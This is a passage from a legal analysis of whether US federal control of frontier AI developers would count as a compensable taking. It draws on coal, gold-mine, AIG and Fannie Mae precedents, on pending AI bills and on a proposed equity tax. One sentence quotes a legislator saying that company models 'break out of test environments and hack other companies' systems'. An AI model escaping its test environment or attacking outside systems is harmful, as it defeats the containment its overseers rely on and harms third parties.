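A similar law for AI could declare that all models above some level of capability belong to the United States, and leave a board to decide what their owners should receive. This would settle whether the government had taken property, but the taking would still be expensive. In 1946 few private owners had anything to claim because the government had financed almost all American production of fissionable material, whereas private investors have paid for most frontier AI models. Congress also limited the patent ban to inventions with no other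 use, but the model that an agency wants for military planning may also earn the example lab most of its $40 billion a year.

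## Regulation that controls a developer without seizing it

Congress could leave AI companies in private hands while deciding which models they may train and release. Such rules could cost owners far more than a rated order or a secrecy order, but courts rarely require the government to compensate them. To win compensation, owners would have to show that a rule is severe enough to count as a regulatory taking or that it gives the government possession of their property.

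### When a regulation goes too far

The idea that a regulation can be a taking comes from *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922). In 1878 a coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyer had accepted the risk that the ground would sink. Pennsylvania later banned mining that would make houses collapse. The Mahons, whose house stood on the land, sued to stop the company from digging. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, eight to one. Justice Holmes wrote that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every law that lowered property values, but that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking. He concluded that Pennsylvania's law went too far because a right to coal is worth little without the right to mine it.

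Holmes did not explain how far is too far, and the answer depends heavily on what a court compares the loss with. In *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987), the Court considered a similar law that made companies leave 27 million tons of coal in the ground. If that coal was a separate piece of property, the companies had lost all of it. The Court instead compared it with all the coal in their mines, found that it made up less than 2%, and ruled five to four that there was no taking.

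The Grand Central case, *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), supplied the three factors that courts still use.

Economic impact is the loss in the property's value. The Court measured Penn Central's loss against the whole site, so the company could not claim that the city had taken all of a separate property, the air above its terminal. The Court also considered the company's right to transfer its unused building rights to nearby plots. A loss normally has to be very large to support a claim. In 1926 the Court upheld a zoning ordinance that had cut the value of one company's land by about 75%, and in *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) the Federal Circuit rejected a claim over an 18% loss. If a rule cut the example lab's share price by 40%, that loss would probably not be enough either.

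To judge reasonable investment-backed expectations, the Federal Circuit considers whether the owner worked in a highly regulated industry, knew about the problem behind the new rule and could have anticipated the rule. AI companies' own statements would weaken their case on this test. In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Senator Schiff wrote in September 2026 that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

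The owners could reply that the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS also describes, so people who invested then could reasonably expect light rules. That is fair, but a political position is much weaker support for that expectation than the written promise of secrecy that helped Monsanto. Their better answer is that a company can ask for safety testing without expecting a ban on its main product.

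In judging the character of the government's action, courts mostly ask whether it resembles a physical invasion or a general program that adjusts burdens across the economy. A licensing rule for all frontier developers looks like a general program, but a rule that in practice reaches only one company is more suspect. Congress could write such a rule without naming the company by setting a high enough threshold for computing power. Arguing that a rule will not work does not help an owner under this test, because the Supreme Court held in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) that a law's ineffectiveness does not make it a taking.

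### Total losses and temporary bans

Landowners can avoid this weighing if a regulation leaves their land with no economic value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986. Two years later the state banned new houses there, and a trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a total loss of this kind is a taking unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

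The *Lucas* rule may not protect AI models, because they are not land. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, warned owners of personal property that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. A developer could answer that it keeps its models and sells what they produce, so they are more like a factory than merchandise. The argument is reasonable but untested, and the judges in the Massachusetts tobacco case could not agree on whether the rule covers trade secrets.

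Temporary bans are harder still to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), officials stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they planned how to protect the lake. The owners said they had lost every use of their land for that time. The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. The *Penn Central* factors therefore applied, although the Court said bans longer than a year deserve special skepticism.

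That reasoning fits AI models badly. A lakeside plot is as useful after 32 months as it was before, but a frontier model is not. Suppose a regulator temporarily blocks a model that would have earned the example lab $10 billion in the year before a better one replaces it. If a court considers the model alone, the ban has permanently destroyed its entire value. If the court considers the whole lab, the loss is 2% of $500 billion. *Keystone* favors considering the whole lab, since it finances, trains and sells its models as one business.

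### The order that closed the gold mines

No court has decided whether an order to stop training AI models is a taking. The closest precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958).

In early 1941, American defense planners were short of copper and other nonferrous metals and of the machinery to mine them. They gave gold mines the lowest priority for equipment, and by March 1942 the mines in this case were using only the equipment they already had. The copper mines then ran short of skilled workers, partly because of the draft and partly because other industries paid more. The gold mines had the only remaining pool of such workers.

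On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208. Operators of nonessential gold mines had to begin closing immediately, stop breaking new ore within seven days, and stop everything except maintenance within 60 days. The order exempted small mines and let owners apply for exceptions. In November the Board also barred owners from disposing of certain machinery without permission. It revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

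The Board did not take possession of any mine, force any owner to sell equipment or assign any miner to a new job. It expected that owners with idle machinery would sell it to essential mines and that laid-off miners would look for work in copper mines, but disappointingly few miners moved.

The owners began suing in 1950. The Court of Claims dismissed the first case but later held that six companies were entitled to compensation. It rejected the claims of three others because they had not shown that they could have kept operating without the order. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million.

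The Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. Justice Burton wrote that the government "did not occupy, use, or in any manner take physical possession" of the mines or their equipment. At the Pewee Coal Company's mine, by contrast, officials had made the managers government agents and kept the mine running. The gold mine owners also argued that L-208 was arbitrary, because earlier orders already kept them from getting scarce equipment and the Board had no authority to move workers. Burton answered that L-208 also stopped them from using up equipment they already had, and that the Board could consider the effect on labor as long as it did not draft anyone. The Court treated the owners' losses as "incidental" to lawful regulation and considered temporary economic losses minor compared with the other sacrifices of war.

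Justice Harlan thought the order had in substance temporarily confiscated the mines. He wrote that it was the only order of the war that expressly required a lawful, productive industry to shut down at severe cost. In his view, a gold mine had no other use, and the government had "acquired all that it wanted", namely idle mines and unemployed miners. He objected to making payment depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the premises. Justice Frankfurter, the other dissenter, wanted the Court of Claims to decide whether a 1952 statute had already given the owners a right to payment.

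### An order to stop training

A federal order to stop training would share the features that decided *Central Eureka*. Officials would forbid an activity without taking possession of anything, and the owners could still rent out their chips. AI labs would be better off than the mines in one respect, because they could keep selling their existing models. Suppose the example lab spends $15 billion of its $52 billion a year on training. If it had to stop, its costs would fall to $37 billion and it would earn $3 billion a year instead of losing $12 billion. The government would cite that profit, but the owners would respond that their share price depends on models the lab has not built yet and could fall by far more than half if the ban had no end date.

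The wartime setting of *Central Eureka* is the weakest point in the comparison. Even Harlan accepted that economic controls affect everyone to some degree under total mobilization, so courts are right to hesitate before awarding payment. A peacetime order would burden only a handful of companies. The government could reply that *Penn Central*, which had nothing to do with war, relied on *Central Eureka* for the principle that each case depends on its circumstances.

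Delay would also hurt a lab more than it hurt the mines. They stayed closed for almost three years, but the gold was still in the ground when the order ended. A lab that stopped training for that long would restart with outdated chips and models, and its foreign competitors would have kept training.

An order to stop training, however, would probably rest on the danger of the models themselves, which would give the government an additional defense that it lacked for L-208, since the gold mines were not closed because gold was dangerous. If officials instead halted private training to move researchers and chips to a federal AI project, the case would look very much like L-208. It would also give owners their best chance to persuade the Supreme Court that Harlan was right.

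Owners would have to prove that the order caused their loss. A lab that could not have found the chips or the money for its next training run might recover nothing, like the three mining companies that lost in the Court of Claims. A lab that considered the order irrational should ask a court to block it, since Burton noted that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction. The government would probably win a dispute over a short halt that applied to every frontier developer, but a permanent ban would be a much closer case.

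### The bills before Congress

Three major bills in December 2026 would give the federal government control over frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in what else they would allow.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
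|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government testing against federal standards |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the company |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes |

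**Release approval.** The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes* (1985), a dispute over permits to fill wetlands, that requiring permission is not by itself a taking, because the government might grant it. Owners also bear the cost of normal delays. If the example lab's $10 billion model waited three months for approval under the MONITOR Act, the lab might lose $2.5 billion and recover none of it. A developer would have a better claim if the regulator held an application for most of a model's commercial life without deciding, since the Federal Circuit treats extraordinary delay as a possible taking.

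The administration already reviews models before release, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize this practice. The existing reviews make it harder for developers to argue that they did not expect such a requirement.

**Blocked models.** The developer's loss from a refusal depends on what it may still do with the model. If the example lab could not release a model but could use it internally to write code or train a smaller one, the model would keep some of its value. The SAFE AI Act covers internal as well as external deployment, so an order under it could bar the lab from using the model at all. The lab would then have its best argument for a total loss, but it would need a court to extend *Lucas* beyond land and to consider the model separately from the rest of the business.

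The strength of a lab's takings claim would also depend on when it trained its model. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would not start for 18 months. A lab that trained a model during those months would know the terms, as Monsanto did when it kept submitting data after 1978, so it would have a weaker claim than a lab that had finished its model before Congress acted.

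Developers might already struggle to claim that such regulation surprised them, though. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, reported that the bill included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Another bipartisan bill that month would have let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Investors need not assume that every bill will pass, but a court would find it relevant that members of both parties had proposed such powers.

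**Limits on capability growth.** The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

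Limits on training would be the hardest for owners to challenge. A model that nobody has trained yet is not property, so the owners would have to base their claim on the chips, weights and business they already have. Most of those assets would still have other uses. If a limit left $8 billion of chip time idle each year and the lab rented it to other companies for $6 billion, its direct loss would be $2 billion a year. The owners could also claim the fall in the lab's share price, but a court would treat much of that as lost future profit.

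None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore face state limits as well, and the state would have to pay any compensation for those.

### Government evaluators on company premises

The draft SAFE AI Act, released on December 2 according to Targeted News Service, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. This raises a different problem from the rest of the bill, because under *Cedar Point* even part-time access to private property counts as a physical taking.

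Under the Court's exceptions, the government does not owe compensation for isolated trespasses, or for entry that long-standing law already permits, such as a lawful search. It can also make access a condition of a permit, license or registration if the condition is related to the permit's purpose and roughly proportional to the risk. The Court said that reasonable health and safety inspections should easily meet these requirements.

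Federal inspectors work inside private businesses every day. They inspect carcasses in slaughterhouses, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, whose operators must give them free office space. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities would do a similar job.

The companies would answer that using a computer program is not a privilege that the government can grant in exchange for concessions. In the raisin case, the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a government benefit, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. The question is therefore whether a frontier model is more like raisins or a hazardous product such as a pesticide. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors clearly think frontier models are dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman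 Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Courts would probably accept the comparison to hazardous products for public release. Testing before internal use is less familiar, but the incidents Jacobs describes happened before release, which is good evidence that a model can harm outsiders while still inside the company.

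The exception would not cover evaluators who copied the lab's training methods for a defense agency, because that, unlike reading a model's test results, is not clearly related to safety. Congress also could not avoid the problem by sending in private evaluators, since the union organizers in *Cedar Point* were private individuals too.

Even if the evaluators' presence were a taking, the payment would be small. Suppose they occupied offices that would rent for $2 million a year and used $100 million of the example lab's computing capacity. The lab could claim $102 million. If their findings led the government to block a model, the loss would come from that decision, and a court would assess the lab's claim for it under the *Penn Central* factors.

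### When control becomes possession

Suppose Congress went further and gave a federal officer power to direct the example lab's research, assign its staff and decide who may use each model. The lab would keep its assets and shareholders, but its owners would argue that the officer had taken possession of the business.

As in the raisin case, the form of the law would not defeat the owners' claim. *Lingle* explains that even the tests for regulatory takings look for restrictions equivalent to seizing property or ousting its owner. The coal seizures show that the government can take over a business and leave its managers in place. A lab's value lies largely in deciding what to build and whom to serve, so owners who can no longer make those decisions have lost much of what ownership gives them.

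*International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) helps the owners too. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all the electricity that a company at Niagara Falls could produce. The company generated it with water that a paper mill had a right to draw, so the mill had to stop for months. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's right to the water, even though no official had occupied the mill. An officer who assigned the lab's chips to federal projects would similarly be putting private property to public use, not just keeping it idle.

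The government would reply that regulators already tell businesses in detail what to do without seizing them. Bank regulators can remove executives for unsafe practices, and utility commissions set prices and decide whom a company must serve. If each of these powers were a physical taking, the government would have to pay for much ordinary regulation. The government could also cite *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which owners of mobile home parks complained that local rent control and state limits on evictions let tenants occupy their land indefinitely at low rents. The Supreme Court found no physical taking, because the owners had chosen to rent out the land and state law still let them change its use.

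*Yee* suggests a sensible test, which is whether the lab can refuse. If the officer can reject a project but the lab decides what to do instead, the officer is regulating. If the lab must carry out the officer's projects and cannot withdraw its chips, the government has possession of at least those chips. The SAFE AI Act's growth limits count as regulation under this test because CAISI would restrict development without choosing the research. Power over staff matters less alone because employees can resign, but it would be evidence of who was running the business.

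A court could find that the government had seized only part of the lab. If the officer used a fifth of its chips for a year, and that capacity would have rented for $5 billion, the government would owe about $5 billion. If the officer also chose the executives and controlled every release, the owners could seek compensation for temporary possession of the entire business. They would need to prove that the officer used these powers. The Marion & Rye Valley Railway recovered nothing because federal officials had never given it an order. A lab in this position should therefore record every instruction it receives and what it would otherwise have done.

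## Shareholder claims after the AIG and Fannie Mae takeovers

Even if federal control of an AI developer amounted to a taking, the right to sue might belong to the company rather than its shareholders. In September 2008 the government took control of the insurer American International Group (AIG) and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders of all three later sought tens of billions of dollars. They have recovered nothing under the Takings Clause, partly because judges held that the claims belonged to the companies.

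### The AIG loan

AIG had sold a form of insurance on mortgage-related securities, and when the housing market collapsed, its customers demanded cash. On Friday, September 12, 2008, the company told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion, according to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017). Over the weekend the figure passed $75 billion. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday, which made private money even harder to find.

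On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve offered AIG an $85 billion loan. The interest rate was 12%, while other troubled institutions were paying about 3.5%. AIG also had to replace its chief executive and give the government 79.9% of its equity, which the government would keep even after AIG repaid the loan. All but one of the directors thought this was better than bankruptcy, so the board accepted without a vote by the common shareholders.

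AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government converted its stake into common stock in 2011 and had sold all of it by December 2012, for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued in November 2011 for more than $40 billion. AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, controlled Starr. About 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. Starr argued that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares, which made the stake an illegal exaction, meaning property the government obtained without legal authority. Starr also argued that if the Federal Reserve did have that power, the government had taken the shares and owed compensation.

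In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims found an illegal exaction after a 37-day trial. He held that the Federal Reserve could lend in an emergency and charge interest, but that no statute let it take a borrower's equity or run its business. The takings claim therefore failed, because a taking requires authorized government action.

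However, Wheeler awarded no money. Owners must show what their property would have been worth if the government had not acted. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt, leaving shareholders with "100 percent of nothing", a phrase he borrowed from one of AIG's advisers. Starr had based its claim on AIG's closing price of $3.31 on September 24, but the loan was supporting that price. Wheeler was uneasy about the result because it allowed a government rescuing a company with an emergency loan to impose almost any terms without paying damages.

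In May 2017 the Federal Circuit vacated his ruling on the equity stake, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue. The court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers or what the shares would have been worth.

### Direct and derivative claims

A shareholder brings a direct claim for a personal loss and keeps any money the court awards. A derivative claim belongs to the company, which receives any award even if a shareholder brings the case. Courts tell the two apart by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the money.

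Suppose the government seized chips worth $50 billion from the example lab, and its shares fell from $500 to $450. An investor with 10 million shares would lose $500 million, but only because the lab had lost the chips. If the lab recovered $50 billion, the share price should return to $500, so paying the investor separately would compensate for the same loss twice. If the government instead seized the investor's 10 million shares, the lab would lose nothing and the investor would have a direct claim for $5 billion.

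Shareholders have a harder claim when the government takes new shares instead of existing ones. Suppose the lab had to issue 4 billion new shares to the government for nothing, giving the government 80% of the company, about the same as its stake in AIG. The business would still be worth $500 billion, but each of its 5 billion shares would now be worth $100, and the original owners would have lost $400 billion. Starr argued that a stake of this kind was no different from seizing four out of every five existing shares. The Federal Circuit disagreed, reasoning that issuing stock for too little harms the company itself, and that the fall in the value of each existing share merely results from that harm.

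This rule can leave the original owners far short of full compensation. If the example lab sued and won $400 billion, it would be worth $900 billion, or $180 a share. The original owners would recover only $80 billion of their loss, because the rest of the award would benefit the government as the lab's 80% owner. To restore the original owners' position, a court would have to cancel the new shares.

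Delaware, where AIG is incorporated, used to let shareholders sue directly if a controlling shareholder made the company issue too much stock to that controlling shareholder. Starr could not use this rule because the Federal Circuit held that a lender with overwhelming bargaining power is not a controlling shareholder. Delaware's highest court abolished the rule in 2021.

Starr also brought a claim over a 2009 vote that merged every 20 of AIG's issued shares into one, which made room for the government to convert its stake into common stock. By then the government was the majority shareholder, and it accepted that Starr could sue directly. But Starr lost because the evidence showed that the main purpose of the merger of shares was to keep AIG's share price high enough to stay listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

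Before bringing a derivative claim, a shareholder must normally ask the directors to have the company sue. Starr did so, and AIG's board refused in January 2013. The government had already sold its last shares, so the directors no longer answered to it as a shareholder, but a company that taxpayers had just rescued still had obvious reasons not to sue the government. After the board's refusal, the trial court dismissed Starr's derivative claims.

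The conflict would be sharper if the government still controlled the board. Federal appointees running the example lab would have to decide whether it should sue the government that appointed them. Delaware law lets shareholders sue on a company's behalf without first asking the board when the directors cannot judge impartially whether to sue, so the lab's owners could probably bring the case without the appointees' approval. But Congress can try to block such suits too, as it did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

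### The sweep of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee mortgages that banks have made. Congress chartered them, but private shareholders owned them. After the companies suffered huge losses, a July 2008 law created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and let it run them as conservator, with control over their business and assets. The FHFA took charge on September 6, with the consent of both boards. Under the law, it also acquired the shareholders' rights.

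The Treasury promised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac up to $100 billion each, and later $200 billion each. In return it received preferred stock that paid a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for a nominal price. By June 2012 the two companies had drawn $187.5 billion and owed the Treasury about $19 billion a year in dividends. They sometimes had to draw more money from the Treasury to pay those dividends.

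On August 17, 2012, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a "net worth sweep". Each quarter the companies would pay the Treasury everything they had above a small reserve, which left nothing for other shareholders. In 2013 they paid $130 billion instead of the $19 billion due under the old formula. By the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than that formula required, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2026).

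The shareholders argued that their stock gave them a right to share in future profits, and that the sweep had transferred this right to the Treasury. Jones Day's brief for one group of investors in *Owl Creek Asia v. United States* described the sweep as the nationalization of solvent and very profitable companies.

In February 2022 the Federal Circuit rejected these claims in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States*. The court agreed that the FHFA had acted as the government, not merely as the companies' manager, when it adopted the sweep. But it held that the shareholders' claim was in substance that the companies had overpaid the Treasury, and that this claim, as in the AIG case, belonged to the companies.

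One investor, Andrew Barrett, also sued on the companies' behalf. The government replied that the 2008 law had given his right to do so to the FHFA. That would leave the agency to decide whether the companies should challenge its own agreement. In a 1999 bank case, the Federal Circuit had let shareholders sue despite a similar law because of this kind of conflict of interest, but the D.C. Circuit later refused to read that exception into the 2008 law. The Federal Circuit did not decide the question in Barrett's case because it found that the companies had no valid claim for him to bring.

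The court's main reason was that a financial company has no right to keep the government out when the law lets officials place it in conservatorship. Without that right, the court said, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no property interest in their net worth that the sweep could take. The court added that both companies had consented to a conservator with very broad powers. The sweep was also not an illegal exaction, because the Supreme Court had held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the 2008 law authorized it.

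The decision's argument about property is its least convincing part, because a power to take charge of a troubled company does not obviously include a right to keep its profits indefinitely. But the Supreme Court declined to hear the shareholders' appeals in January 2023, and the decision still binds the Court of Federal Claims.

Other shareholders sued separately on the companies' behalf for more than $133 billion. To overcome the 2022 decision, they argued that the Supreme Court had changed the law in 2023 with *Tyler*, which stops governments from avoiding payment by abolishing traditional property rights. The Federal Circuit ruled against them in *Fisher v. United States* in August 2025. Because Barrett had already litigated the companies' claim and lost, no one else could pursue it on their behalf. The court also found *Tyler* consistent with its 2022 decision, which had relied on long-standing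 rules about regulated banks as well as on the 2008 law.

Shareholders have had more success with contract law. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a judgment of $812 million, including interest, because the FHFA had broken an implied promise of good faith in the shareholders' contracts with the companies. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that even investors who bought their shares after the sweep could recover. But the award was less than 1% of the extra money the Treasury had received, and the court refused to let one group seek $48 billion. The Federal Circuit had also held that shareholders could not bring this kind of contract claim against the United States itself, because their contracts were with the companies.

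### Three defenses against a solvent AI developer

The government defended the AIG and Fannie Mae takeovers by arguing that the companies had consented, that shareholders lost nothing compared with what they would have had without a rescue, and that it already had power over regulated companies. All three defenses would be weaker if the government took over a healthy AI developer.

Whether the developer consented would depend mostly on what its board did. Judges have disagreed about whether a company facing bankruptcy has a real choice, and Judge Wheeler thought AIG was "at the Government's mercy". He held that consent is no defense to an illegal exaction, but it can defeat a takings claim. A solvent developer that sells shares to the government when other investors would also buy them has made an ordinary bargain. If its board refuses and the government takes the shares anyway, officials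 cannot argue that the developer consented. If the board gives in because officials threaten the developer's licenses or contracts, the claim is harder to make and might depend on whether the demand was an unconstitutional condition.

Directors should also be careful about what they agree to in an emergency. In *Fairholme*, the boards' consent to conservatorship in 2008 counted against a claim over a profit sweep the government adopted four years later. If the example lab let in federal managers during a crisis, its board should specify which powers they would have and when those would end.

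The no-rescue comparison would not help the government much. Without a seizure, the example lab's shares would still be worth $500 each, because investors are willing to fund it despite its losses.

The defense based on existing regulation is the most dangerous to owners in the long run. But today no statute lets a federal agency place an AI developer in conservatorship, and AI developers, unlike banks, have not long operated under the threat of federal control. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had federal charters, so their shareholders' contracts incorporated the 2008 law. Owners of a state-chartered AI developer have a much better argument that they never accepted such a risk.

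However, Congress could create a conservatorship power for AI companies. The FHFA used its new power less than six weeks after the 2008 law passed. If an AI agency acted as quickly, the lab's owners should have a strong argument under *Tyler*, because *Fisher* defended the earlier ruling partly by pointing to decades of bank regulation. Their argument would weaken if the law had been in force for ten years and the lab had raised most of its money since then. A law that only required safety tests or release permits would not weaken their argument in the same way, because it would not authorize a takeover.

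### A developer that needs a federal rescue

The government's position would be much stronger if an AI developer ran out of money. Suppose investors stop funding the example lab, its share price collapses, and it has one month of cash left. The government lends it $30 billion and receives 4 billion new shares, or 80% of the company. After the announcement, the shares trade at $40, making the original owners' shares worth $40 billion and the government's worth $160 billion.

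The owners' loss depends on what a court uses for comparison.

| Comparison | Loss |
|---|---|
| Without the loan, the lab would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless | Nothing |
| Without the loan, a private buyer would have paid $100 a share | $60 billion |
| The court counts the market value of the shares the government received | $160 billion |

The government would rely on Wheeler's reasoning. His ruling no longer has any force, but he took its test from a 2014 Federal Circuit decision that still requires owners to show what their property would have been worth without the government's action. That case involved car dealers who lost their franchises during the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler.

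The owners could cite the raisin case, in which the Supreme Court, a week after Wheeler's ruling, refused to deduct the program's benefits from the growers' compensation. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, argues that this approach could have let AIG's shareholders claim the actual market value of their stock. But the Court has also said that the government should not have to pay for value it created, so a court would be unlikely to award the full $160 billion, much of which would exist only because of the loan.

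The $60 billion claim is more realistic if the owners have good evidence that private funding was available. AIG looked for private investors during a worldwide panic and found none willing to provide enough money. An AI developer might fail while cloud companies and rival labs still had money to buy it, and even a low bid would show that its shares were worth something. The buyer would have to be able to close the deal, or at least provide a temporary loan, before the developer's cash ran out.

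The cause of the funding crisis would matter too. If investors fled because officials had unlawfully blacklisted the lab, the owners should argue that the court must consider what would have happened with neither the blacklisting nor the loan. Otherwise the government could push a company toward bankruptcy and then take most of it for nothing. If investors had instead lost confidence in AI companies, the owners could not make this argument.

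Even with good evidence, the lab's shareholders would face the problem that defeated Starr's claim. The claim over the new shares would belong to the lab, and its board would have voted for the rescue. The shareholders' best protection would be the terms the board obtained before accepting the money, such as a shareholder vote, a limit on the government's stake or a right to buy the shares back at a fixed price. If the government broke a promise it had made in those terms to the shareholders themselves, they could sue directly.

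## Equity stakes obtained by tax, pressure or bargain

AIG gave up most of its equity because it was about to run out of cash. A healthy AI developer needs no rescue, so the government would have to take shares by statute, buy them, or use its power over the company to obtain them. The owners' claim to compensation is strongest if a statute takes their shares, and it weakens as the transfer looks more voluntary.

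### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders introduced his plan in the Senate on June 18, 2026, as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose an excise tax on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centers, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics. The company would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock, even if its charter capped the number of shares or required a vote.

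The example lab would have to issue 1 billion new shares. The business would still be worth $500 billion, but each share would fall from $500 to $250, and the original owners would lose $250 billion. The lab could not dilute the government's half later, because whenever it gave new shares to its staff, it would owe the Treasury the same number. If it underpaid the tax, it would owe enough shares to bring the government's stake to 60%.

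Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. A commission of seven presidential appointees would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. These directors could put goals such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's finances.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office based the $7 trillion figure in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* on current valuations. The bill went to committee the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further action by mid-August. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

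### A tax or a taking

Whether obtaining an equity stake counts as a tax matters because taxes are not takings. The Supreme Court has called that "beyond dispute", though it has left open the possibility that a levy could be so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation.

Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that the Sanders plan is clearly a taking rather than a tax. An ordinary tax falls on income or on the value of property, but this one would transfer part of the property itself, and Sanders openly wants the control that comes with it. Somin writes that if calling a seizure a tax were enough to make it one, the government could take over a house by calling that a tax payable in land-use rights.

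The best-known defenders of a tax paid in equity are the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed a one-time version in *Sharing the Algorithm*. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that taxes need not be paid in cash, and cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, recalls the economist Dean Baker's point that a 21% corporate tax already makes the government something like a 21% partner in every company. On that view, collecting the tax in stock only changes the form of the partnership.

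The oyster case is weaker support than it looks. In the raisin decision, the Supreme Court distinguished it because Maryland owned the oysters to begin with and the packers had not disputed the state's power to treat their business as a privilege. The Sanders bill seems to make a similar argument about AI, since its findings call AI "a public resource" built on humanity's collective intelligence. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists payment for that contribution among Sanders's main reasons. But a declaration by Congress would not give the public ownership of existing models. In reply to the argument for payment, Somin says that almost everything people make draws on other people's knowledge, and that authors whose work a developer copied illegally can sue the developer themselves.

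Baker's comparison explains the transfer of profits but not of votes, because a company that pays a 21% tax still chooses its own directors. Avi-Yonah, who broadly supports the plan, thinks control is the main reason to adopt it and would add a "golden share", a special share that gives the government power over major decisions. Giving the government that control may be good policy, but it makes the plan harder to defend as a tax.

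A court could also reject the levy without ruling on the Takings Clause. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, which include taxes on owning property, among the states by population. The Sanders bill describes its levy as an excise on AI activity, but every company above the $200 million threshold would owe half its stock, regardless of size. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* argues that a tax divided by population is workable again, with other fiscal measures to even out the burden, but the bill does not divide its levy this way.

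A court would probably find a taking, because the company must hand over half of its voting stock and cannot pay cash instead. A court would be much less likely to find one if Congress imposed a cash tax that companies could choose to pay in nonvoting shares.

Even a successful claim would not fully compensate the original owners unless a court canceled the new shares. The claim would probably belong to the lab, as the claim over AIG's new shares belonged to AIG. The government would then get half the benefit of a $250 billion award through its shares, leaving the original owners $125 billion short.

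### Intel and the stakes that followed

The Trump administration has acquired its stakes by agreement. On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, below the closing price of $24.80. The government paid the total of about $8.9 billion with money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Two weeks before the agreement, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) quotes the deal's terms and argues that it was a taking.

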